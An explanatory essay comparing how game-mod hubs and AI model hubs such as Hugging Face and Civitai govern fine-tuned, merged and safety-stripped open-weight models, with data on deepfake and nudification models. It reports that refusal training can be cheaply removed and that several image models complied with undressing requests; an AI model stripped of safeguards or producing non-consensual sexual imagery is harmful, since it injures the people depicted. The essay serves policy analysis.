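# Governing fine-tuned and merged open-weight AI models: lessons from game modding

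## Mods, model derivatives and the sites that host them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and anyone with a copy can run the model, change it and publish the changed version. The changed version is called a derivative, and the original is its base model. Many derivatives have ordinary purposes, such as drawing in a particular style or answering better in a particular language. Some produce sexual images of real people or answer requests that the original developer had trained the model to refuse, and some uploads contain malicious code.

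Players have altered computer games and shared the alterations, called mods, since the 1990s, before people did the same with AI models. Large websites now host these mods. The site operators and the companies that own the games have had to deal with harmful uploads, malware, stolen work and disputes over credit. How much of their experience applies to AI models depends on how similar the two practices are, starting with the files people share.

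### How a mod reaches a player

A mod is a player-made change or addition to a game, shared as a file. It may change how a sword looks, repair a fault that the publisher (the company that owns or sells the game) never fixed, or rebuild the whole game. *Building the Perfect Game* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes modders as outside developers or enthusiasts who enjoy a game or want to improve it. Mods occasionally grow into separate series. *Defense of the Ancients*, for example, began as a mod for *Warcraft 3*.

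Mod sharing started with level files. *Doom*, which id Software released in 1993, kept its levels, pictures and sounds in data files separate from the program, so a player could swap in a new level without changing the program. Players wrote level editors and traded the results over bulletin boards, early internet servers and discs. Sharing later moved to hubs, sites where users upload and download such files. Nexus Mods has operated since 2001 and is strongest in role-playing games such as *Skyrim*. CurseForge grew around add-ons for *World of Warcraft* and mods for *Minecraft*. Valve opened Steam Workshop in 2011 inside Steam, the shop where many players buy their games.

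To publish a mod on Nexus Mods, a modder uploads the files, usually as a compressed archive, and types in a creator's name. Nobody has to prove that name, and Lee and colleagues found the field too noisy to use, with "me" a frequent entry. The mod's page shows its description, images, files, download count and endorsements. An endorsement is an upvote that only people who have downloaded the mod can give, and there is no downvote. The player then copies the files into the game's folder by hand or uses a mod manager. Nexus Mods' own manager, Vortex, puts the files in place and sorts the load order, the sequence in which the game reads them. Load order matters because two mods may change the same thing, and the one loaded later often overrides the other.

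On Steam Workshop, a player only has to subscribe to a mod once, and Steam installs it and downloads each new version the modder uploads. These automatic updates deliver fixes quickly, but they would deliver a malicious version just as fast to players who decided to trust the mod months earlier.

### Open weights and four ways to alter them

Open weights let outsiders do a lot, though less than the phrase "open-source AI" suggests. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) point out in *Open-Access AI* that developers such as Meta publish a model's weights but withhold its training data. A person can run and adjust the model with the weights alone. Rebuilding it from scratch or moving it to a different architecture also requires the training data, which nobody can recover from the weights.

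Adjustment takes four main forms. The simplest is the fine-tune, a model whose weights someone has changed by further training on new data. Nobel and colleagues give the example of an engineer who retrains a general language model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes in his style. Fine-tuning may change every weight slightly, and it produces a complete new copy of the model, often many gigabytes in size. The same method can produce a safety-stripped model, which has lost its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. One such derivative of Meta's Llama is called "badLlama", and Nobel and colleagues put the cost of removing a model's added safeguards at under 200 dollars.

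A LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation) achieves much the same with far fewer numbers. A neural network keeps its weights in large rectangular tables, or matrices. Take one of them, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It has 16,777,216 numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning may change them all. LoRA training leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added, and the model runs with

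W′ = W + BA

B and A have 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the original. At two bytes a number, they take up about a quarter of a megabyte instead of 34 megabytes. The width that B and A share, here 16, is the adapter's rank. It limits what the adapter can do, because every row of the change BA is a mixture of the same 16 rows of A. A change this limited is usually enough for a narrow purpose, such as one face or one drawing style. Rank 16 is also a realistic choice. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) surveyed image adapters on one large hosting platform and found that 47.4% of those whose rank was known had rank 16 (CSAM is child sexual abuse material).

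An adapter normally holds a pair of thin matrices for each of many matrices in the base model, and it does nothing without that model. Users can load several adapters at once and adjust the strength of each, much as players stack mods. They can also merge an adapter permanently by multiplying each pair together and adding the product to the matching base matrix. If they publish the resulting full-size model, it has no separate adapter file to inspect.

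A merge combines the weights of two or more models, usually without further training. In the simplest kind each new weight is a weighted average of its counterparts:

W_merged = λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the person merging chooses. With λ at one half, a weight of 0.20 in one model and 0.40 in the other becomes 0.30. Each number needs a counterpart, so the models must share an architecture, and in practice they mostly descend from the same base. That common descent explains a good part of why so crude a method works at all. Suppose the first model is W + D₁ and the second W + D₂, where W is the base and each D is the change that one fine-tuner made. The equal average is then

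W + ½D₁ + ½D₂

Averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base produces the base weights plus half of each model's changes. This requires no training data, and the person doing it doesn't need to know what either fine-tuner did.

Compression, the remaining form, stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, so the model fits on a smaller machine but loses some accuracy.

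People chain these operations. One person may merge two fine-tunes, another compress the merged model, and a third upload the compressed copy under a new name. A file's provenance is the record of who made it, what they made it from, and how they changed it. If that record is missing or false, an investigator may instead use a lineage test, which checks statistically whether one model derives from another.

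Most of the items that users publish on Civitai, a hub for image-generating models, are adapters and similar add-ons, which need a compatible base model. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 232,164 items that users had published there between November 2022 and January 2025. Adapters and similar add-ons made up 94.04% of them, and complete models, which users of such sites call checkpoints, made up 4.28%.

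Model derivatives are distributed much like game mods. On Hugging Face, the main general-purpose hub, the uploader creates a page for the model, adds the weight files and writes a description, called the model card, which may name the base model and a licence. Some licences contain use restrictions, which forbid particular uses of the model. The uploader can also switch on gating, so that users must log in, accept terms or get approval before they download. The file format affects safety, because a file in the older pickle format can run code on the user's machine when a program loads it, whereas a safetensors file holds only data. Many programs fetch a model from the hub by name and take the newest version unless the user specifies one, which is similar to Steam's automatic updates.

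### How large the hubs are

Hugging Face had more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users in September 2026, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), in which NVIDIA's chief executive announced its agreement to buy the site. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) collected 1,122,334 models from 247,838 accounts there up to December 2024, so the total grew to more than two and a half times that number in 21 months. Both counts include original models as well as derivatives.

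Nexus Mods has fewer files and many more members. Its latest totals are over 827,600 mods from more than 135,000 authors, with 72.1 million members and 21.9 billion downloads. When it reached ten billion downloads in February 2024, it had 539,682 mod files, 128,361 authors and 47 million members. Since then, downloads have more than doubled and membership has grown by about half, while the number of authors has risen by only about 5%. With roughly one author for every 530 members, rules for uploaders apply to far fewer people than warnings for downloaders have to reach.

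Figures for Civitai are older and do not agree well. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors in November 2024. The Wikipedia article *Civitai* dates the 3 million to a year earlier, which fits better with the 3.2 million new users in the site's own transparency report for 2024. If both figures are right, the site had about 6 million users at the end of that year. The transparency report also lists 320,300 models and other resources published in 2024, more than *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* found for the site's whole history up to January 2025. Perhaps the company counts separate versions, or files that have since disappeared.

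Civitai is one of several hubs that carry image models. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) covers eight, including LiblibAI, ModelScope, SeaArt and TensorArt. One of them, CivArchive, mostly keeps descriptions of models and links to files on other sites. With so many hosts, files removed from one site may move to another along with their users, a problem known as displacement.

Totals of this kind overstate how much there is to police, because most files get little attention. Choksi and colleagues cite earlier work in which fewer than 1% of Hugging Face's models drew most of the downloads and likes. Mods seem to follow a similar pattern. In January 2018, Lee and colleagues found that 9,521 of the site's 230,581 mods had at least 1,000 endorsements and belonged to one of the 20 most-modded games. A hub with a small staff could therefore check the files that most people download, but it would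 miss a harmful file with forty users.

### Who plays which part

The same four parts recur in both settings.

| Part | In game modding | In open-weight AI | What they control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the original | Publisher, such as Bethesda | Base developer, such as Meta | The licence and the design of the original; a publisher can also patch the game and may run its servers |
| Maker of the alteration | Modder | Fine-tuner, or someone who merges or compresses models | What the file does and how its page describes it |
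| Host | Mod hub, such as Nexus Mods, CurseForge or Steam Workshop | Model hub, such as Hugging Face or Civitai | Which files appear on the site and who may download them |
| User | Player | Deployer: anyone who runs the model, privately or in a product for others | Where the file runs and for what purpose |

The comparison with game modding is inexact in places. A player is normally the last person in the chain, while a deployer may put a model behind an app that thousands of people use without knowing which model it is. The hosting sites differ too. Nexus Mods distributes files for games that run on the player's own machine, while Civitai also runs models on its site. In 2024 its users made 599.6 million images and videos and trained 445,600 adapters there, and on-site generation brought in about 80% of its revenue. Civitai can therefore intervene when people generate on its site as well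 as when they download files.

Other differences are more fundamental and could make the comparison fail for particular measures. A mod usually needs the game, and the publisher can change that game or block modified copies from online play. A LoRA adapter also needs its base model, but copies of the base are already on thousands of private disks, where they run without any connection to the developer. A full fine-tune or merge doesn't need a separate base model.

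A mod's code can usually be read. Many mods consist of scripts, settings and pictures, and even when a modder has compiled the code, an expert can take it apart and find the line that steals a password. Choksi and colleagues note that model weights, by contrast, are not clearly legible, so a reviewer can't look for such a line and has to judge a model mostly by running it and checking its output.

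A bad mod mostly harms the people who install it, by corrupting a saved game or infecting a computer, though some mods, such as cheats, also spoil online matches for other players. A harmful model often hurts someone who has never heard of the hub that hosts it. Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 public requests on Civitai in which users offered payment for models, adapters or images, and 323 of them asked for the likeness of a real person. Someone who downloads a model that makes nude images of a stranger has got what they wanted, so they have less reason to report it than someone who downloads malware. A hub that waits for its own users to complain will therefore receive far more reports about malware than about these models.

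### Why modding, when open-source software is the usual comparison

Writers on open models turn more often to open-source software for lessons than to game modding. Nobel and colleagues examine that comparison and find that it holds only in part. Contributors to an open-source project can read its code and propose changes to the original, or they can split off their own version. Someone who has only a model's weights cannot tell with any confidence what a proposed change would do, and so cannot contribute in this way. The licences differ as well. Llama 3.2's licence forbids certain uses, and the standard definition of open source does not allow such restrictions. Activity on Hugging Face fits this account. Choksi and colleagues found that only 8.5% of the models they collected had attracted any comments or proposed changes, and they describe models as static releases that their makers rarely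 update.

A modder adds to a product that somebody else built, usually without its source code and on the owner's terms, and the addition seldom becomes part of the original. Lee and colleagues mention earlier research that described modding as an open-source approach to extending closed-source software. Fine-tuning a model whose training data remain secret is similar. Mods also get little joint maintenance. The 9,521 popular mods in the study had a median of two releases, often close together, and the uploaders of 7,361 had turned off the hub's bug-reporting tool, though players reported many faults informally elsewhere.

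Open-source software is probably still a better guide than game modding to dealing with malicious code, since its package registries have long faced attackers whose real targets are companies. It offers less guidance on sexual content, real people's likenesses, or creators' anger when their work is re-uploaded under another name. Mod hubs have had to make rules about all of these for users who are mostly hobbyists.

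## What hosts forbid and how they decide

A hub can write rules about what a file contains, what its uploader says it is for, whom it depicts and how the uploader must label it. These rules require different evidence, some of which is far easier to get than the rest.

A moderator needs the file and some knowledge of the law to identify illegal material. A mod that contains an indecent picture of a child breaks the rule whatever the uploader intended. To enforce a rule about purpose, moderators have to infer what somebody intended, mostly from the title, the description and the sample pictures. If a hub forbids files that depict real people without their consent, its staff have to recognise that a face or name belongs to a real person and then find out whether that person agreed. Labels and gating are less work for a hub because the uploader does most of it. The uploader marks a file as adult,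 the site hides it from users who have not asked for such files, and staff step in only when the label is missing or false.

### Nexus Mods: features, intentions and subjects

Nexus Mods' *File Submission Guidelines* are most exact about child characters. A mod that changes a child's appearance must not make the clothes removable by ordinary means within the game, add sexual features or open romance quests to the character. The standard is the original game, and a moderator can install the mod to check each point. The uploader's explanation doesn't affect the result.

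Other clauses depend on the uploader's intent, so two people could upload the same file and get different decisions. For example, changing a character's race, or removing pronouns that the developer put into a game, breaks the rules when the uploader clearly means to be divisive, stir up hostility or marginalise a group.

In August 2022 somebody uploaded a mod for *Spider-Man Remastered* to Nexus Mods, an ordinary image swap that replaced the Pride flags in the game's New York with American ones. The uploader used a second account with a joke name. According to Engadget's *Nexus Mods bans 'Spider-Man Remastered' patch that replaced in-game Pride flags*, the site's administrator took this as a sign that the person meant to troll and knew the site would not allow the mod. Staff removed it and banned both accounts. GamesRadar's *Mod site deletes anti-Pride mod for Spider-Man* quotes the site's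 statement that, if the uploader had used the main account, "we would have simply removed the mod". The site would therefore have removed the mod in either case, but it banned the uploader because of the evidence of intent. PC Gamer's *World's biggest mod site bans mods replacing Pride flags* reported that ModDB, another large mod hub, also removed the mod and banned the users involved.

Nexus Mods banned all new mods on sociopolitical issues in the United States from 28 September 2020, weeks before a presidential election, and later extended the ban indefinitely. In a statement reproduced in Game Informer's *Nexus Mods Bans Political Content Ahead of November US Election* (2020), the site complained of low-quality mods, polarising views and users who traded insults, and said its staff had "neither the time, the care or the wish to moderate such things". Under the ban, moderators only have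 to recognise a mod's subject, not judge its maker's intentions. In January 2025 the site removed a mod that put Donald Trump into the game *Marvel Rivals*, and some users accused it of bias. The site replied, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, that it had also removed mods of Joe Biden and Barack Obama. Staff can apply such a ban evenly, but it also excludes affectionate and satirical mods that would have bothered hardly anyone. For other real-world subjects, the site accepts respectful mods under a "Real World Issues" tag, which users can block.

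Adult mods also stay on the site under a tag. Nexus Mods' *The Law and Adult Content* explains that new legal duties in the UK and EU required the company to either remove adult content there or check some users' ages, and that it chose the age checks.

Because of the volume of uploads, staff enforce most of these rules only after a user reports a problem. Nexus Mods' *Moderation Policy* warns that a file's presence on the site does not mean anyone has approved it. Staff can hide a file while they investigate, then restore it or remove it for good. The uploader may get an informal notice, a public warning, limits on the account or a ban.

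Nexus Mods also aims only to control what its own site hosts. PC Gamer's *World's biggest mod site shows no patience for bigoted mod* reports that after the site removed a mod that erased a queer relationship from *Baldur's Gate 3*, its staff wrote that removal "only means it cannot be found at Nexus Mods". In 404 Media's *Nexus Mods Says Good Riddance to Bigoted Starfield Mods*, the company likewise denied policing what people do to their own games. This limited aim is much better suited to a mod that swaps a flag than to a tool for making nude pictures of other people.

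### A model as content and as tool

A moderator can usually look at the parts of a mod that might offend. Gorwa and Veale (2024) argue in *Moderating model marketplaces* that a model is harder to judge because it is both content and a tool.

A model is content in the sense that people can get material back out of it. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and one open model, GPT-J, memorised at least 1% of its own. Models can also combine scattered facts into a biography, or produce a person's voice saying words they never recorded. If a simple prompt reliably brings out an illegal picture, hosting the model comes close to hosting the picture, as hosting a compressed archive of it would. UK law already points in this direction, since its definition of an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child includes data that someone could convert into one.

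The same weights can be used to write a lesson plan or a stream of abuse, depending on what the person running them chooses. A model can also supply an automated system with new abusive pictures indefinitely, so it can cause more harm than a single picture that distresses the people who see it. A hub that wants to prevent harm therefore has to judge what people will do with a file, often before they have done it.

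Hugging Face faced this problem in 2022, when it had no content policy. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, had fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the message board 4chan. He let a chatbot built on the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post there more than 30,000 times, and he uploaded the model to the hub. Three days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he did not support the experiment, but he was willing to leave the model up if Kilcher added disclaimers and switched off the features that let visitors run it with a click. Switching those off would have stopped casual visitors from using the model, but not people able to download and run the file. Staff eventually blocked access altogether, and one user objected that "a model is a tool".

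Gorwa and Veale describe three bases on which a hub could decide such cases. It could judge the intended use from the model card, title and description. It could act only once it learns of realised misuse. Or it could act on likely use, given what the model can do. They compare these with the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability, the last of which applies whatever a person meant or knew. They argue that intended use is the easiest for a hub to establish, because realised misuse requires monitoring what happens outside the site and likely use requires foresight and expertise.

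GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, had already faced a similar argument over hacking tools. In 2021 it removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a mail server, although security researchers normally publish such code once a fix exists. After protests and a consultation, it adopted a narrow rule aimed at attackers who use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. GitHub can apply this rule against actual misuse because it can see what its servers deliver, whereas Hugging Face cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded and run at home.

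### The written rules at Hugging Face and Civitai

Hugging Face's first terms of service, in May 2021, contained little beyond a ban on misleading or unlawful content. A policy of August 2022 set rules for comments but left decisions about models to public discussion. In June 2023 the company put comments and models under one list of restrictions.

The company's current policy is dated 10 April 2025. It forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as archived in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The words "designed to" make intent the test. The policy also forbids content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", which is harder to interpret. A model attempts nothing by itself, and almost any model that programs well can produce malicious code if someone gets it to comply, so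 the company presumably means something narrower.

The company forbids sexual content that users create without explicit consent or use for harassment, any sexual content involving minors, and content that violates a third party's privacy, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*.

One duty comes closer to a test of likely use. Before uploading, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that others could use the content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes this clause but indexes it as a duty on Australian users. It also quotes a catch-all clause that lets Hugging Face moderate other content as machine learning advances, holding consent "as a core value" when it does.

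Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes milder steps than removal that staff can take, including gating a model, reducing its visibility and adding a "Not For All Audiences" tag.

Hugging Face has handled politics less consistently than Nexus Mods. In 2023 it removed models that made the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing, in one case because the licence of an underlying program ruled out political use. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of Joe Biden's voice stayed up. Nexus Mods could answer a charge of bias by pointing to its removal of content about other presidents, but Hugging Face could not do the same because it had no general rule on political figures.

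For years Civitai forbade users to portray real people in any "mature or suggestive context" but allowed models that generated a real person's likeness. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) explains that a model did not strictly break the rules as long as the sample pictures on its page were decent, whatever people generated after downloading it. In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors and reports that users re-uploaded thousands of the banned models elsewhere.

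Modding has a close parallel. The developer of the dinosaur game *ARK: Survival Ascended* prohibits mods that use the names, images or likenesses of real people, except the creator's own or with explicit permission, according to CurseForge's *Studio Wildcard's Moderation Guidelines for ARK Survival Ascended*. Under such a rule, a moderator does not have to show that anyone intended harm, because the creator needs permission from the start.

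### How many models of real people the old rule allowed

Hawkins and colleagues also counted the celebrity models that Civitai hosted under its earlier rule. Through the site's programming interface, they collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models with a total of 14,908,183 downloads, and 80% of the models carried the LoRA tag. Uploaders had tagged 4,998 of them "sexy" but only 77 "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). Because the site banned explicit depictions of real people, uploaders had good reason to avoid the explicit tags, so the rarity of those tags is poor evidence that the models had innocent purposes.

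Not all of the subjects were celebrities. Tags linked 1,165 of the models to Instagram, and one subject had fewer than 10,000 followers there. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model, while one account had shared 975, nearly 3% of the total. Banning a few accounts could remove a noticeable part of this material, but most of it would remain.

Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 reasonably popular image models from the Stable Diffusion and Flux families on Civitai and Hugging Face. They read the names and descriptions and classed 2,081 as deepfake models, meaning models intended to imitate an identifiable person. Deepfake models made up 18% of the sample from Civitai and 4% of the sample from Hugging Face. About 96% of the deepfake models imitated women.

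Hugging Face's policy at the time forbade content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented". Civitai had no equivalent rule, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The Civitai sample contained only LoRA adapters, the usual format for models of a person's likeness, and Civitai attracts people who want to make pictures. The researchers still found 197 likeness models on Hugging Face despite the rule, and no mention of consent on any of the model cards they examined.

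For ethical reasons, the study generated no images, so its figures describe what uploaders offered and how often users downloaded it. Nobody knows how many of the 15 million downloads led to a sexual picture.

### Tools that run on the hub

Hugging Face distributes files and also lets users publish Spaces, small web applications that let visitors run a model from a browser without installing anything. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examined how easily people could use Spaces to make non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual pictures of real people who have not agreed to them). Bouchaud and Semenzin work with AI Forensics, a group that investigates technology platforms.

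On 25 June 2026, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task. They then used a language model to search the source code of those that produced pictures or video for safeguards. Only 3% of these Spaces checked the output, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. The researchers also identified the models behind the site's nine highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one short, plain request to undress that person. Seven of the nine complied. The sample is small, but visitors would see these tools first, and the researchers did not try to get around refusals.

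To find out what people wanted from such tools, the researchers also published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded the user's input and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week, these decoys received 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages. An AI model classified the submissions, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

They found that 73% of the requests, or roughly 790, were sexual. Of these, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests in a week, or 6.7%, targeted a minor.

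The share could be lower than 73% on such Spaces when they work, although Bouchaud and Semenzin treat that figure as a lower bound because nothing on the decoys' pages invited sexual use. A user who got an error may have tried again in different words, and each version would have counted. People with ordinary edits to make also have many other tools, while commercial services may refuse requests to undress somebody. The researchers also could not tell how many of the people pictured were real. Still, hundreds of sexual requests arrived within a week at tools that were not advertised for sexual use.

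Two days after publication, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Delangue to ask what the company would do. According to her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), the researchers reviewed the code of nearly 500 Spaces. The letter also cites reports that Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers adopt, and maintained that it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. The company's argument has some merit, because a Space runs whatever code its maker uploads.

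Bouchaud and Faddoul, in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, replied that a hub could test most of these Spaces from outside. They found that 83% of the 55 most prominent image-editing Spaces use Gradio, a framework whose built-in interface accepts requests from other programs. A testing program could send each Space a picture, then check whether the result is sexual and whether the face still matches. The face check is needed because people also make sexual pictures consensually, or of nobody in particular. Bouchaud and Faddoul built such a system, and by August 2026 it had found several Spaces that would undress whoever appeared in the picture. The system can miss sexualised poses in which the person stays clothed, and it cannot catch celebrity fakes made without a starting picture. Still, it shows that a hub can get evidence of likely use for one narrow capability without much expense.

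Hugging Face has tended to start from complaints instead. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a discussion on one Space's page, a staff member, no-mad, told the owner that the company had received several reports, and asked for guardrails against illegal or restricted uploads.

A host should not need to test files that announce a forbidden purpose. In June 2026 the news site Transformer found that one Hugging Face user had more than a dozen adapters explicitly intended for nude deepfakes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that the file names showed the adapters were for use with BigLust, a base model that people mainly use for pornography, and that none had an age check. Its *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* noted that in July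 2025, after Transformer sent the company the addresses of similar models, the company removed some but not all of them. The rule was clear and the evidence was in the file names, so the weakness here was in how the company looked for violations.

### Safety-stripped models and the word "designed"

The rule itself is less clear for language models stripped of their safeguards, because people remove refusals for many reasons. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported for Transformer that in July Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, about 0.2% of the 2.9 million models on the site. The count leaves out any such models that their uploaders did not tag.

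In early October the company removed a derivative of GLM-5.3, a capable open-weight language model, whose uploader had marketed it as "abliterated for offensive cyber" ("abliterated" commonly means safety-stripped). A second safety-stripped GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Another uploader's derivative also stayed up, whose page described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed that it had produced working ransomware in tests.

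Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and not the others. Perhaps nobody had reported the others. Staff may also have reasoned that offensive security includes legitimate work by people companies hire to attack their own systems. Either way, an uploader could not have predicted these decisions from the published policy.

### Four uploads under the same rules

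Suppose Hugging Face receives four uploads. The first is a base model that writes good code and refuses most requests for help with crime. The second is the same model with its safeguards removed, described on its model card as answering every question. The third has the same weight files as the second but is advertised on its page for breaking into company networks. The fourth is a LoRA adapter for an image model, trained on twenty photographs of a private person. Its page gives a first name and shows ordinary portraits.

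| Upload | Under Hugging Face's written rules | What a test of likely use would find | Evidence that decides under the written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Allowed | Able to help an attacker, but mostly refuses | The general purpose on the card |
| General safety-stripped version | Probably allowed | Able to help, and seldom refuses | The absence of a forbidden purpose on the card |
| Same weights, advertised for attacks | Forbidden | Exactly the same as the general safety-stripped version | The card alone |
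| Adapter of a private person | Unclear under the privacy clause; forbidden if the page offers sexual use | Makes a convincing likeness, which a suitable base model can show nude | Who the person is, whether they consented, and any stated sexual use |

The general safety-stripped version and the one advertised for attacks contain identical bytes. A hub can confirm this by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice matches only when two files are the same. The purpose rule therefore separates them by description alone, and the uploader can rewrite a description in a minute. If staff delete the page that mentions attacks, anyone can still download the same weights from the other page. If the uploader had trained the advertised version further on examples of attacks, "designed to" would refer to something in the weights that a test might detect.

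The rule still has some use, because an advertisement helps people find attack tools and gives staff evidence about the uploader, much as the second account did in the *Spider-Man* case. Nexus Mods also forbids misleading descriptions, so a modder who conceals what a file does breaks a separate rule. A similar requirement would accomplish little for model hosts, since a model card that promises an answer to every question is accurate.

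GitHub considers wider evidence. It bars projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" using AI to make non-consensual sexual images, and its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* explains that staff judge a project in context, including how its makers configure and market it. Under such a rule, a file name that pairs a woman's name with a pornographic base model could be enough evidence of a violation. The rule doesn't help distinguish two identical files whose uploaders differ only in how frank they are about the files' purpose.

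A rule about likely use would treat the two safety-stripped uploads alike, but it is hard to say which other models it should cover. The base model has the same abilities, and a hub could measure them, as Anthropic did when it tested GLM-5.3 on browser exploits. Removing safeguards takes few resources, so a hub that banned every model that could help an attacker without them would lose most of its strong language models. The hub could instead require models to refuse a minimum share of harmful test requests. Both safety-stripped uploads would fail and the base model would pass. However, developers also publish models straight after initial training, before anyone has taught them to refuse, and many of those would fail too.

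The main question about the adapter is whom it depicts rather than what it is for. Civitai's present ban would cover it even with no mention of sex, but a moderator would see only a first name and a face. Software can compare the face with a collection of celebrities' faces, but a private person is unlikely to be in it, and the pictures might show the uploader. Only 3.6% of the requests to AI Forensics' decoys involved recognisable people, so checking for famous faces would miss most of the people at risk.

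Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hubs require uploaders to declare whether the person depicted has consented, and to supply evidence before the model goes online. That would move the work from the moderator to the uploader, as the *ARK* rule does. An uploader could still falsely describe the subject as an invented character. The hub would then probably learn the truth only if the person, or someone who knew them, found the adapter and complained.

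## What happens after a harmful upload is removed

When a hub deletes a file, everyone who has already downloaded it keeps their copy and can upload it elsewhere. The celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai had an average of more than 400 downloads each, so copies of most of them probably existed elsewhere before the site banned models of real people. Whether such a ban reduces misuse depends on how many people find those copies, make their own models or give up.

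### How Civitai's banned models reached Hugging Face

Civitai tightened its content policy on 23 April 2025, and Wang and colleagues observed a sudden mass migration of models to CivArchive the next day. When Civitai announced its ban on models of real people in May, it gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed the files. Users had already begun to organise an archive on the chat service Discord, and 404 Media reports that the announcement greatly sped up their work. They shared a program, hosted on Hugging Face, that copied models in batches from Civitai to Hugging Face.

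In July 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. The archivists had given them names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching there for a celebrity's name would not have found them. The archivists had built a separate website where a user could enter a model's old name, former Civitai address or hash and get a page with sample images and links to the copies on Hugging Face. The reporter used this website to find the models, working from a list of deleted models from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two researchers at the University of Zurich.

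Those researchers counted at least 50,000 models of real people that Civitai had deleted, so 404 Media found about a tenth of them. The true share was probably higher, since hundreds of people in the Discord channel were still finding and uploading models. They may also have saved the most popular ones first, so that tenth could have met much more than a tenth of the demand. Some similar models were already on Hugging Face before the ban. One that sexualised a teenage-looking actress had been there for almost five months when Transformer reported on it in July.

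Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, and more than a week later the models were still up. After Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links, the company removed some of the models but left the main uploaders' accounts open. Transformer soon found many more deepfake models from the same users. The company's head of communications asked people to report such content. When Transformer checked again in June 2026, most of the accounts still existed, though they had lost some or all of their files. The model of the actress was gone, but many similar adapters remained on the site.

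Hugging Face could have searched more thoroughly, because it already records a SHA-256 hash for each model file, as the archivists' website did. With the Zurich researchers' list, staff could have found every unaltered copy, whatever its name. An uploader could defeat this check by changing one byte, but then users couldn't use the hash to confirm that they had the original. A match would also prove only that Civitai had banned the file, so staff would still have had to decide whether it broke Hugging Face's own rules. Those rules didn't explicitly ban likenesses of real people, and two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might well want to mock.

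### A simple model of displacement

Suppose a hub removes a file that 100 people would have misused. Let r be the share of them who find another copy, and d the share of the rest who make their own. Then

remaining misuse = r + (1 − r)d

If r is 0.4 and d is 0.1, 40 out of 100 people find a copy and 6 of the other 60 make one, which leaves 46% of the misuse. If r rises to 0.9 and d stays the same, 90 find a copy and one of the other ten makes one, which leaves 91%. The ease of finding copies therefore matters a lot when few people can make their own. If d were 0.9, the same two values of r would leave 94% and 99%, so hiding the copies would achieve very little. These numbers are only illustrative, as nobody seems to have measured r or d for any model hub.

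The formula leaves out people who switch to a different tool. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* examines 20 popular, easily found websites that undress people in photographs and whose users don't need a model file. If half of the 54 people who gave up in the first example used such a site instead, 73 of the original 100 would still make the pictures.

Malware is different because its victims never wanted it and don't look for another copy after a hub removes the first. The main risk is therefore a copy that nobody has noticed. In November 2026 Hugging Face disabled five malicious models that users had downloaded 2,428 times. Faisal (2026) reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that one copy was still available from Ollama, another service that distributes models.

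### What the evidence suggests for image adapters

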